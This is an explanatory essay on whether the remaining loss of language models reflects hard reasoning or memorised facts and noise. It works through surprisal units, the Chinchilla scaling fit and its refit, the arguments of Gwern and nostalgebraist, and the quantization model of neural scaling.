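# The claim that the last bits of language-model loss encode the hardest reasoning

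## What language-model loss measures and how much of it is left

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the program) to lower the loss, which is the average error of its predictions. The loss falls quickly at first, as the model learns spelling, common words and grammar, and then more and more slowly.

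Researchers disagree about what makes up the remaining loss, which is falling slowly. One view, long used to argue for building larger models, is that models learn the easy patterns first, and the remaining errors occur where prediction requires inference, planning and a model of the world. If so, a small further drop in loss should bring a large gain in intelligence. The rival view is that the remaining loss comes mostly from names, figures, rare words and other particulars, which a model either memorises or cannot predict at all. Because both views are about what the loss consists of, this section first explains what it measures and how much is left.

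### Surprisal, loss and their units

Models read text in tokens, usually words or parts of words, and a program called a tokenizer does the cutting. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it beforehand. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Loss is the mean surprisal over all the tokens of a held-out text, one that developers keep out of training. Here is a sentence of six tokens, with invented probabilities:

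| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1/2048 | 11 | 7.62 |
| boils | 1/64 | 6 | 4.16 |
| at | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| degrees | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| . | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |

The surprisals add up to 24 bits, or 4 bits per token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.443 bits, so the same loss is 2.77 nats per token. The sentence has 27 characters, counting spaces, so the loss is 0.89 bits per character. Almost half the total comes from the first word, which the model predicts without any context.

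Suppose another tokenizer treats "100 degrees" as one token, and the model gives it the same joint probability as before, one in eight. The total is still 24 bits, but five tokens now share it and the loss per token rises to 4.8 bits, although the predictions are no worse. Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers therefore divide by the length of the text, using the conversion in *Byte Language Models* (2026):

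bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (nats per token) ÷ ln 2

In plain English text, a byte is one character. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained on a web corpus of 96 gigabytes and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes per token. So one nat per token on that corpus is about 0.34 bits per byte.

The unit used to measure loss can change a result. In *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026), a new rule for merging characters into tokens cut test perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) by 12 per cent but bits per character by less than 1 per cent. The unit can also reverse a ranking. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives extrapolated losses for C4, a corpus of cleaned web text. Llama's loss is lower than that of a model called DCLM per token (2.35 nats against 2.70) but higher per character (0.76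 bits against 0.71).

Bits per byte is not entirely neutral either. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) scored untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, these untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

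The corpus matters at least as much as the tokenizer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports the loss of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, on many kinds of text. The loss ranges from 0.337 bits per byte on computer code to 1.111 on a collection of mathematics problems, with general web pages at 0.667. This is a threefold difference with the same model and tokenizer, so a loss figure means little without the name of the text it was measured on.

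### The part that training can remove

Some of the loss would remain for any predictor. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token in a given context and q for the model's. Then, averaged over contexts,

loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, the entropy of the text, is the irreducible loss and is the same for every model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the reducible loss, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If someone in a story tosses a fair coin and the next word is "heads" or "tails", a perfect predictor still loses 1 bit. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 90 per cent loses 0.15 bits when the coin lands heads and 3.32 bits when it lands tails. Its average loss is 1.74 bits, of which 0.74 is reducible.

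In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) interpret the second term, the reducible loss, as the information about the next token that the context contains but the model's prediction misses. The two are equal if the model is calibrated, meaning that tokens it rates at 70 per cent follow 70 per cent of the time. In the paper, recalibrating 45 public models reduced the loss by less than 0.34 per cent, so the condition roughly holds in practice.

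Nobody knows the true distribution p, so a measured loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy of the text, as *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) notes. The bound tightens as models improve. To estimate the entropy itself, some experiments have people guess the next letter or word, while scaling research mostly fits a curve to the losses of many models and extends it to infinite scale.

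### The Chinchilla fit

Kaplan and colleagues had described the decline with a pure power law in model size, under which doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. (Why loss should follow a power law at all is a question for theory.) Such a curve runs down to zero, and they remarked that the trend would have to flatten before then. Hoffmann and colleagues built the flattening into the formula. From more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, they fitted

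L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which in their words "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". A/N^α is the loss added by finite model size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, since the network takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

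Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 0.163. The reducible loss is their sum, 0.247 nats, or about one eighth of the predicted total of 1.94. This means the model gives the actual next token about 78 per cent of the probability an ideal predictor would give it, taking the geometric mean over tokens. Doubling both parameters and data would take four times the compute and reduce the loss by a further 0.046 nats, or 2.4 per cent.

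These few tenths of a nat are the "last bits" in dispute. The figure is an average, so it doesn't show how the loss is distributed across tokens. A reducible loss of 0.247 nats on every token gives the same mean as 4.9 nats on one token in twenty and none on the rest. A gap of 4.9 nats is the difference between predicting the correct token with near certainty and giving it a probability below 1%.

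### How firm the figure is

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for about 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the points in a published chart, then fitted the same formula again. The original constants fit these points poorly. Part of the error came from rounding the data exponent, which is 0.2849 in the source files, to 0.28. The rest came from a fitting procedure that stopped before it converged, as the original team confirmed. The table applies each set of constants to Chinchilla's size and data, and the sums use unrounded terms.

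| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Predicted loss | Reducible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 | 13% |
| The same, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 1.92 | 12% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, main refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.97 | 8% |
| The same, with five outlying runs kept | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.125 | 2.01 | 6% |

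The predicted loss varies by less than a tenth of a nat across the four rows, but the reducible part halves. Nearly all of that reduction is in the data term, because a fit can offset a smaller data term with a larger E. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 on their E, which is about a fifth of the reducible loss their fit predicts. Chinchilla is also well outside the fitted range, with more than four times the parameters of the largest model in it and nearly three times the tokens.

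Later work suggests that better arithmetic will not settle how much loss is left. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for constants that fit the runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When these fits were extended to 300 times the largest training budget, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The choice of formula also matters. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) finds a substantial floor with the Chinchilla formula and one close to zero with a rival formula, Farseer.

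E also applies to only one body of text and one tokenizer. A separate fit for C4 in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) implies a value of about 1.87. For web pages from August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334, and they call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. On the same pages, a 9.7-billion-parameter model called Delphi has a loss of 0.446, so between 25 and 42 per cent of its loss is reducible. That share should be larger than Chinchilla's, because Delphi is much smaller and had much less training, but the width of the range comes entirely from uncertainty about the floor.

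A fitted E is whatever loss shows no sign of falling within the range of the runs. If no model in the sample could do some kind of inference, and larger models came no closer to it, the fit would count the resulting loss as irreducible, along with the true entropy of the text. Some of the loss from the hardest reasoning might then be in E rather than in the part that scaling is supposed to reduce. The Chinchilla data neither exclude nor support this possibility.

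### Noise, stored fact and inference

We can roughly estimate how much loss remains without knowing what it consists of. Three unfinished sentences show the kinds of error that matter here.

- "The woman at the bus stop said her phone number was …" Neither the preceding text nor anything else a reader could know settles the digits. Detail of this sort is noise.
- "Marie Curie was born in the year …" The answer, 1867, does not follow from the sentence, but many other texts contain it. It is a stored fact: a model can predict it only by having learned it elsewhere.
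- "Ana had seventeen eggs, broke nine, and was left with …" No text need ever have mentioned Ana's eggs. The word "eight" follows from the context by a step of subtraction, and this is inference.

Noise belongs to the first term of the identity, the entropy of the text, E. No model at any scale can reduce its expected loss on a stranger's phone number, or on a writer's free choice between "big" and "large", below a fixed minimum. Unforeseeable names and numbers therefore cannot make up the reducible part, however many of them a page contains. When a model's worst predictions are full of surnames and serial numbers, their loss is mostly E, so they don't show that only trivia is left to learn. The rival view depends on details that a model could still learn, such as birth dates, place names, the titles of minor books, and the wording of much-copied passages.

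The division between reducible and irreducible loss is a little less clean than the examples suggest. Even when a surname is unforeseeable, a model can lose more than the minimum by misjudging how common the name is, and this excess is reducible because name frequencies can be learned. Whether something is unforeseeable also depends on the context supplied. If the woman's business card appears earlier in the text, the model can copy her number from it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a "resolvable" part, which richer context can remove, and a "subjective" part, which it cannot.

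The divergence term combines errors in recalling facts with errors in inference, and the Chinchilla formula does not separate them either. The formula's data term represents limited training, and its size term represents limited capacity. Either limit can make a model worse at both recall and inference, so the two terms do not correspond to facts and reasoning.

Predicting many tokens takes both memory and reasoning. To complete "Marie Curie turned forty in the year …", a model can recall that she was born in 1867 and add 40 to get 1907. Suppose a model with neither the fact nor the skill gives the right year a probability of 1/64, a surprisal of 6 bits. With the birth year alone it might give 1/32 (5 bits), with addition alone still 1/64, and with both 1/2 (1 bit). If the model learns the fact first, the fact lowers the surprisal by 1 bit and addition then lowers it by 4, whereas if it learns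 addition first, the surprisal doesn't change until it learns the fact, which lowers it by 5. The total reduction is 5 bits either way, but the split between memory and reasoning depends on the order of learning, so neither has a single correct share of the loss on tokens like this one.

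## The argument for reasoning and the argument for detail

The best-known statement of the argument for reasoning is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. It was trained only to predict text, but it could translate, do some arithmetic and pick up a new task from a few examples. To explain why practice at prediction should produce such abilities, Gwern followed a model's loss as it fell from the start of training.

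### From letters to freezers

Gwern measures the loss in bits per character. A model that knows nothing about text needs 8 bits for each character, because a byte has 256 possible values. The early gains are large and quick because every character in the corpus is evidence of how common the letters are. Later gains take longer because they depend on rarer patterns.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
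|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | "e" is commoner than "z", and a space comes every few letters |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, along with punctuation, plurals and possessives |
| Under 3 | Which words keep company, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | How words like "after" link the others, so that sentences begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and imitation of genres; a few sentences at a time sound human |
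| About 0.7 | What a human reader knows, by Gwern's figure |

He based these numbers on watching small networks train on single characters, and he warns that they are illustrations and not exact.

The errors change in kind towards the bottom of the table. A model writes that someone is alive and, ten sentences later, that the same person is dead. It predicts that ice cream will "melt" in a freezer. It drifts away from the conclusion an essay was building towards, or loses track of a dozen dinner guests who are scheming against one another. A person would get these words right by thinking about the situation. The model cannot, so it needs extra bits to encode them. Gwern puts the gap between such a model and a human reader at more than 0.4 bits per character and attributes it to everything the model misses. He concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that they are the most valuable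 and take the most intelligence to eliminate.

A model could try to memorise such cases, but Gwern argues that memorising eventually works less well than learning the procedure. A network could probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space it needs to encode the procedure for addition, so memorising works better early in training. But there are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000, and the web contains longer sums. After enough examples, the procedure predicts better than any list the network has room for, and training moves the network towards the procedure.

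Gwern builds on a 2011 passage by Ronan Collobert and colleagues, who trained neural networks on language tasks. They noted that Claude Shannon had estimated the entropy of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character by having people guess the next letter, while a statistical model of letter sequences had reached 1.46. The people had drawn on all their knowledge of the language and the world. Collobert and colleagues asked whether a machine could learn grammar and the nature of the world from the remaining 0.2 bits. That gap is measured from the top of Shannon's range, and it would be nearly 0.9 bits if measured from the bottom. The passage also doesn't establish what accounts for the gap, because people's knowledge of the world includes many plain facts.

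Predicting text can require inference that human readers can't do. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone who compiles a list of numbers with their two prime factors can choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factorise it to predict the factors. With three-digit primes, factorising reduces the loss by up to about 7 bits a line. With 300-digit primes it would reduce the loss by nearly 1,000 bits, but no known method could do it on existing computers in any practical time. A curve fitted to models' losses would count inference that no existing machine can do as part of the irreducible loss.

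### What the errors cost

Gwern uses the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream" to show that an obvious mistake, writing "he" for "she", can add very little to a model's loss. A model that has not learned to link names with gender gives each pronoun a probability of one half and loses 1 bit at that word, while a model that has learned the link loses almost nothing. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, which agrees with Gwern's figure of less than 0.02. The difference would be smaller over a whole corpus, since most sentences contain no such choice.

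He estimates that the alive-or-dead errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss, or less than 1 bit per 10,000 characters (roughly 1,800 words). Filling a gap of 0.4 bits per character would take more than 4,000 separate kinds of error, each adding that much. Over 1,800 words, the gap comes to 4,000 bits. If a typical lapse adds 5 bits, which happens when a model gives the right word 1/32 of the probability it should, the passage must contain 800 lapses, or nearly one for every two words.

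GPT-3 wrote too fluently to have plausibly failed to understand that often. The gap could instead consist of small misjudgements on almost every word, because a model with a weaker grasp of where a text is going spreads probability over too many words. But 0.4 bits per character is about 2.2 bits per word, so the model would have to give the average word only a fifth of the probability a person would give it. Weaker understanding may well explain some of that difference, but Gwern's examples don't show that it explains most of it, and missing facts could account for a large share.

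Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave another example the day after the launch of GPT-4, in a conversation transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the culprit. He argued that a model that predicts the name better has understood the book better.

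Suppose the book has ten suspects and 450,000 characters. A random guess gives a loss of 3.3 bits on the culprit's name, so solving the mystery can reduce the loss there by at most that much, or about seven millionths of a bit per character across the book. A reader who had worked out the plot would also predict the earlier pages slightly better. Predicting the name doesn't always require reasoning, though. If the novel is famous, a model can have memorized the culprit from reviews and plot summaries, and if the author held back the decisive clue, the name is partly noise.

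### The fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3

Tiny reductions in loss might still matter if small reductions had already brought large gains in ability. Gwern cited the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as evidence that they had. He wrote that this step had halved the loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, and asked what a further 30 per cent reduction would bring.

The two figures appear to be in different units. He got 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10, and that gives bits. He got 1.73 from a fitted formula,

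2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) = 1.73

where 3,640 is GPT-3's training compute in petaflop/s-days (one of these is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second). He states no unit, but scaling formulas of this kind normally give nats. A reading in bits is also hard to believe, because 1.73 bits is only 1.20 nats. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts 1.94 nats for Chinchilla, a later and better-trained model, and a floor of 1.69 for any model at all. Their text and tokenizer were different, so the comparison is rough, but the discrepancy is large.

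In nats, GPT-2's loss is ln 10, or 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is about 25 per cent. If anything, this correction helps Gwern's case, since GPT-3 gained its new abilities from half the reduction he thought it had taken. It also means the next step would have been about as large as the last, since the same formula gives a loss of 1.24 for a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, a fall of 28 per cent. However, like the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, the formula has no floor, so it will overstate the drop.

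### Four claims in one slogan

"The last bits are deepest" combines four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. Some of the remaining loss falls on tokens that need inference.
2. Models learn to predict those tokens later than most others.
3. Those tokens account for most of the reducible loss that remains.
4. A bit saved on them adds more to a model's abilities than a bit saved earlier.

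Few people deny that reducing some of the remaining loss requires inference, since text contains sums, plots and puzzles that models get wrong. Whether models learn to predict tokens that require inference late in training has to be measured. The dispute is mainly over whether inference accounts for most of the remaining loss, which would not follow even if models did learn those tokens late.

Suppose a model could still save 3,000 bits on some long text by learning facts and 100 bits by learning to reason. Further training teaches it half the facts and no reasoning. Reasoning is now coming last, and it may matter far more than the facts, but it accounts for only 100 of the remaining 1,600 bits, or 6 per cent. It becomes the larger part only once the model has learned facts that save more than 2,900 bits, or 97 per cent of the original 3,000. A web corpus contains so many rare facts that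 no model may ever reach that point.

This gap in Gwern's reasoning is easy to miss because the word "hard" is ambiguous. He writes that once a model has learned the easy patterns, "what's left are the hard things". But a token can be hard to predict because it takes several steps of thought, or because it states a fact that occurs in only three documents. A model would get both kinds wrong until late in training, and a falling loss does not show which kind it has begun to get right.

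He argues for the value of the last bits by analogy with human decisions. Most of life consists of actions that almost everyone can manage, such as picking up a mug or walking down a flight of stairs. People differ in how they handle rare choices, and one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison. A slightly better average could therefore matter a great deal if the improvement fell on those choices. But a lower average loss brings no such benefit if it comes entirely from better prediction of place names rather than better inference.

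### The case for detail

Gwern raised this possibility himself. He says that before GPT-3, the argument for prediction had always struck him as a magic trick. It reminded him of theoretical algorithms that can solve any problem but require a computer larger than the universe. He worried that the signal from logical reasoning might be so faint that training would take more text than exists, or that a model might go on absorbing "more and more literal data and facts" without ever learning to think. He set these doubts aside because GPT-3 had worked.

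His argument about addition strengthens the last of those doubts. A network stops using its list of sums because a short rule can replace it, but no rule can replace stored facts such as birth years or the largest employers of villages. A birth year drawn from a hundred plausible ones adds 6.6 bits to the loss, about as much as the answer to a two-digit sum the model cannot do. Encyclopaedias, news reports and product pages are full of names and dates, but few contain sums to solve. Since larger models have room for more facts, loss could fall smoothly for a very long time as models grow, while their reasoning hardly improves.

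In the discussion under his post *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist offers what he calls a hand-wavy explanation of how such a model could seem to reason. In his account, a model first learns general regularities such as syntax, then uses them to compress and store its training text. Compression does not require understanding. He says he could not summarise Alexander Grothendieck's treatise on algebraic geometry, but a file-compression program would still shrink it. Given a prompt, the model averages over the many stored texts that resemble it, which cancels out the superficial patterns and leaves something that can look like thought.

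In the same discussion, the researcher janus described asking GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28 per cent of the time when the prompt described the task in ordinary words, 50 per cent when the prompt gave ten worked examples, and 76 per cent when the prompt imitated the documentation of a Python program. The Python version contained no extra information about how to sort. The blogger nostalgebraist took this to mean that GPT-3 had no general sorting procedure, only a blend of partly memorized programming tutorials with short lists in them. janus thought GPT-3 could sort but failed to use the skill in some contexts. The percentages fit either reading. Longer lists would be a better test, because only a general procedure should work on them.

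Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a similar view. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he said that most documents on the web are of very poor quality, and that models have to be so large because most of their work is memorising them. He would like developers to remove much of this memory and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". But his point is about parameters, and the share of parameters that store facts can differ widely from the share of loss that facts explain. A rule takes up the same space however often a model uses it, while every fact needs its own space. A model could therefore use most of its parameters for facts even if the few that encode general procedures accounted for most of the reduction in loss.

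Gwern's doubts later returned. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay whose thesis he rates "unlikely", starts from several puzzles about AI. One is that even GPT-2 appears to predict the next token better than people do, yet does much worse than they do on tests and in practical work. (Chinchilla's 0.667 bits per byte on web pages is also below the human figure of 0.7, though the texts differ.) If the bits just above human level contained most of what people call intelligence, a model that had eliminated them all from its loss should be intelligent. Gwern concedes that something is "clearly missing" from his 2020 account. He suggests that people seem to predict the important tokens better, but offers no measurements. He also proposes that too much memorising works against abstraction, because a network that has already reached a low error by storing details has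 little pressure to find the underlying rule.

### nostalgebraist's reply

In a post he wrote in July 2021 and published unfinished that November, nostalgebraist mainly disputes that falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter. He agrees with the enthusiasts that loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, and that it might reach the entropy of text. He also agrees that a model that had captured every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities. It would have to be able to write a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics, or play every part in a debate among the world's leading economists.

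He gives two reasons. One is that the abilities people care about may all depend on removing the last small amount of loss above the entropy, an amount too small to distinguish from sampling error on ordinary test sets. A model could then get very close to the entropy, at enormous expense, and still lack those abilities.

His other reason is that surprisal is convex in probability, so it drops steeply at first and then more gently as the probability rises. Raising the probability of the right token from 1 to 2 per cent cuts the loss by a whole bit, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent cuts it by only 0.03. Training therefore rewards a model most for improving where it is worst. nostalgebraist concludes that larger models improve a little at everything, and that each skill appears early in a poor form and gradually gets better.

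These two arguments lead to opposite expectations about reasoning. If the last bits of loss encode reasoning, it should hardly improve until the loss is almost at its floor. If convexity spreads improvement over everything, reasoning should begin to improve early, with no final stage reserved for it. Convexity even partly supports the enthusiasts' view, since a model that predicts sums badly can save many bits by learning arithmetic. But the shape of the loss determines only how much an improvement lowers the loss, not how much training it takes. Surprisal is also high on noise, where no amount of training helps.

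nostalgebraist also questioned the premise that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. On most of the standard tests he considered, GPT-3 with a few dozen examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Perhaps larger models were partly getting better at guessing what the tester wanted. Tests of French-to-English translation by janus supported this. When GPT-3 failed on a bare prompt, it had often not attempted a translation at all, and once a prompt made the task clear, further examples added little.

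Several of his forecasts have since failed. He expected larger models to be useful but "banal", to have no kind of intelligence that GPT-2 lacked, and to achieve little through abstract reasoning. Models now write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems. The change was already visible in GPT-4, which Sutskever said could carry out long derivations. He recalled, without being sure of the numbers, that its success rate on a high-school competition had risen from about 2 to 20 per cent from text alone.

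nostalgebraist had also written that scaling almost never makes an ability appear suddenly. By the time he published, he had added a correction: early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, included two on which scores jumped at around 100 billion parameters. A reader later commented that Google's PaLM showed jumps on about a quarter of the tasks.

These failures do not settle the argument about loss, because developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and let them write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. The success of such models does not show what a lower prediction loss alone would have achieved. In the discussion under his post, nostalgebraist had described his own reasoning as a loop where one process proposes ideas and another rejects the bad ones. He doubted that a model trained on prediction would develop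 such a loop internally, and thought it more natural to build one around the model. Later practice supports him more on this narrower point, although the same model now usually both proposes ideas and rejects them.

### When one wrong token spoils the answer

A small fall in loss could have large effects even if it brought no new kind of reasoning. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes this case in Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, writing that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can determine whether it solves a hard problem. If a task takes 1,000 tokens and every token has to be right, raising reliability per token from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent raises the model's success rate from 36.8 to 90 per cent.

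This improvement reduces the loss only slightly. The model completes the whole task with probability 2^−S, where S is the total surprisal of the correct steps in bits, and S falls from 1.44 to 0.14. So a reduction of 1.3 bits over 1,000 tokens, or about a thousandth of a bit per token, is enough for the model to go from usually failing the task to usually completing it. Quadrupling Chinchilla's compute should reduce loss by about fifty times as much, 0.046 nats (0.066 bits) per token, although that figure is an average over ordinary text, not over the steps of a hard problem.

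This is the best argument that late bits are worth more than early ones, but it has limits. janus made a similar calculation under nostalgebraist's post, for a task of 100 tokens. The chance of success rises from almost zero at 90 per cent reliability per token to 37 per cent at 99 per cent reliability and 90 per cent at 99.9. nostalgebraist replied that success rises this sharply only while reliability is passing through that range. He noted that writing a convincing page of prose also takes hundreds of steps, and that models had improved at it smoothly. The calculation also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail, but a model that notices and corrects its mistakes can make many more and still succeed.

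The errors must also be independent. A reader of Lambert's article asked whether a 1 per cent error rate means that a model is slightly unreliable everywhere or that one step in a hundred needs an insight it lacks. In the second case, greater reliability on the other ninety-nine steps achieves very little, and the result depends on whether training ever supplies the insight. Lambert leans towards general unreliability, and suspects that many abilities that seem to emerge with scale are gains in robustness more than in raw intelligence. Sutskever similarly said that GPT-4's reasoning was not yet at the level of its other abilities, and that the biggest obstacle to its usefulness was unreliability. If they are right, the valuable last bits need not involve difficult inference, and some would come from more reliably performing simple steps such as copying a digit.

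Forecasts that human-level AI will arrive within a few years require each affordable increase in compute to save enough bits on the tokens that matter to produce a noticeable gain in ability, and they require these gains to continue until models can do most human work. They don't require inference to make up most of the remaining loss. nostalgebraist asks whether a noticeable gain takes one more factor of ten in compute or a hundred of them. In 2020, Gwern guessed that people had half of GPT-3's loss and calculated that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to match them, which would be available in 2027 if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. He called the extrapolation irresponsible and thought its implausible result was a good reason to doubt that the doubling would last. If the entropy of text is more than half of GPT-3's loss, no amount of compute would reach the target.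 Gwern also came to suspect that GPT-2 had already passed human readers at prediction. If it had, even a correct date for human-level loss would not be the date of human-level ability.

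## What theories of scaling predict about the order of learning

Fitted curves describe how loss falls as models grow but don't explain why. Several theories try to derive the curve from assumptions about what text contains and how a model learns it. Each theory therefore implies an order of learning, including what a model still hasn't learned once its loss is low.

### Learning in order of use

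The theory that bears most directly on the last bits comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that what a model learns from text comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum can be a fact to retrieve, an algorithm to carry out or some other basic skill. They make three assumptions:

1. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has.
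2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which prediction calls on each quantum follows a power law.

Rank the quanta from the most to the least used. The share of tokens that need the kth one is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number that sets how fast use declines. The denominator is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, and it makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that each token needs one quantum, and that its loss is b if the model lacks that quantum and a if the model has it. A model with the first n quanta then has a mean loss of a, plus an extra b − a on every token that needs a later quantum. Replacing the sum over those later quanta by an integral gives

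L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

Here a is the irreducible loss, and the reducible loss is a power law in the number of quanta. The table gives an example with invented values of α = 0.5, a = 1 bit and b = 5 bits.

| Quanta learned | Tokens per use of the newest quantum | Tokens that need a missing quantum | Loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,600 | 7.6% | 1.31 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 million | 0.77% | 1.031 |
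| 1,000,000 | 2.6 billion | 0.077% | 1.003 |

Learning a hundred times as many quanta cuts the reducible loss by 90%. The millionth quantum lowers the loss by 4 bits on each token that needs it, as every other quantum does, but only one token in 2.6 billion needs it.

To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes the same number of parameters. The number of quanta a model learns is then proportional to its size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). For data, they assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn any quantum. A text of D tokens contains D × p_k examples of the kth quantum, so the model learns the quanta up to the rank where this number equals τ, and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.5, halving the reducible loss takes four times the parameters or eight times the text. If τ is 100, a model needs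 about 260 billion tokens to reach the millionth quantum.

This version of the theory predicts that the exponent for data should always be smaller than the exponent for parameters, which can be tested against published fits. The original Chinchilla fit agrees fairly well, since its parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25 and the fitted value is 0.28. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues does not agree. Its parameter exponent of about 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is about 0.37. One likely reason is that the model by Michaud and colleagues treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks, a simplification they acknowledge. In practice, a larger network also learns more from the same text.

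They also built an artificial task to show that a network can learn in this way. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks, each of which requires the network to determine whether the number of ones among three particular task bits is odd or even. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. As the networks grew or were trained on more data, their average loss fell smoothly. The loss on each subtask, however, stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, and these drops came roughly in order from the most common subtask to the rarest.

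Each of the 500 subtasks depends on three bits, so all are equally difficult. The experiment therefore shows that frequency can determine the order of learning when difficulty is constant, but it does not test what happens when difficulty varies or whether language works the same way. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces. On most tokens of real text, they found that loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one.

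### Rare and hard

In this theory, a model learns the facts and skills that prediction rarely requires last. If predicting text requires the population of a village as often as a method of proof, a model learns both at about the same time. It learns a demanding skill that helps on every page before a trivial fact that helps once in a billion tokens. This matches Gwern's view that late gains come from rare patterns, but the theory gives no reason to expect those patterns to involve deeper thought.

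To account for difficulty, we can let the number of examples needed, τ_k, vary between quanta. A model then learns a quantum after reading τ_k/p_k tokens. Suppose a fact comes up once in 10 million tokens and takes 50 examples to learn, while a skill comes up once in 100,000 tokens and takes 10,000 examples. The model learns the fact after 500 million tokens and the skill after a billion, even though the skill comes up a hundred times as often. Similarly, a skill that takes up a thousand times as many parameters as a fact has to save a thousand times as many bits to be worth the space.

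A model may also need to learn some skills before it can learn others. Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent but suggest that a graph of dependencies might be more realistic. For example, a model can't work out when a train arrives until it can read a timetable and add minutes to hours. If multi-step reasoning depends on many such prerequisites, a model will learn it late however useful it is. This is probably the most plausible way for a theory of this kind to predict Gwern's order of learning, but it requires an extra assumption about which skills depend on which.

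The order also depends on the corpus. If developers raise the share of mathematics in the training text from 0.1 to 10 per cent, a skill that helps only in mathematics becomes useful a hundred times as often, and a model learns it after a hundredth as much text. So a skill that belongs to the last bits of loss for a model trained on web pages may come early for one trained on textbooks. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help prediction in the training corpus.

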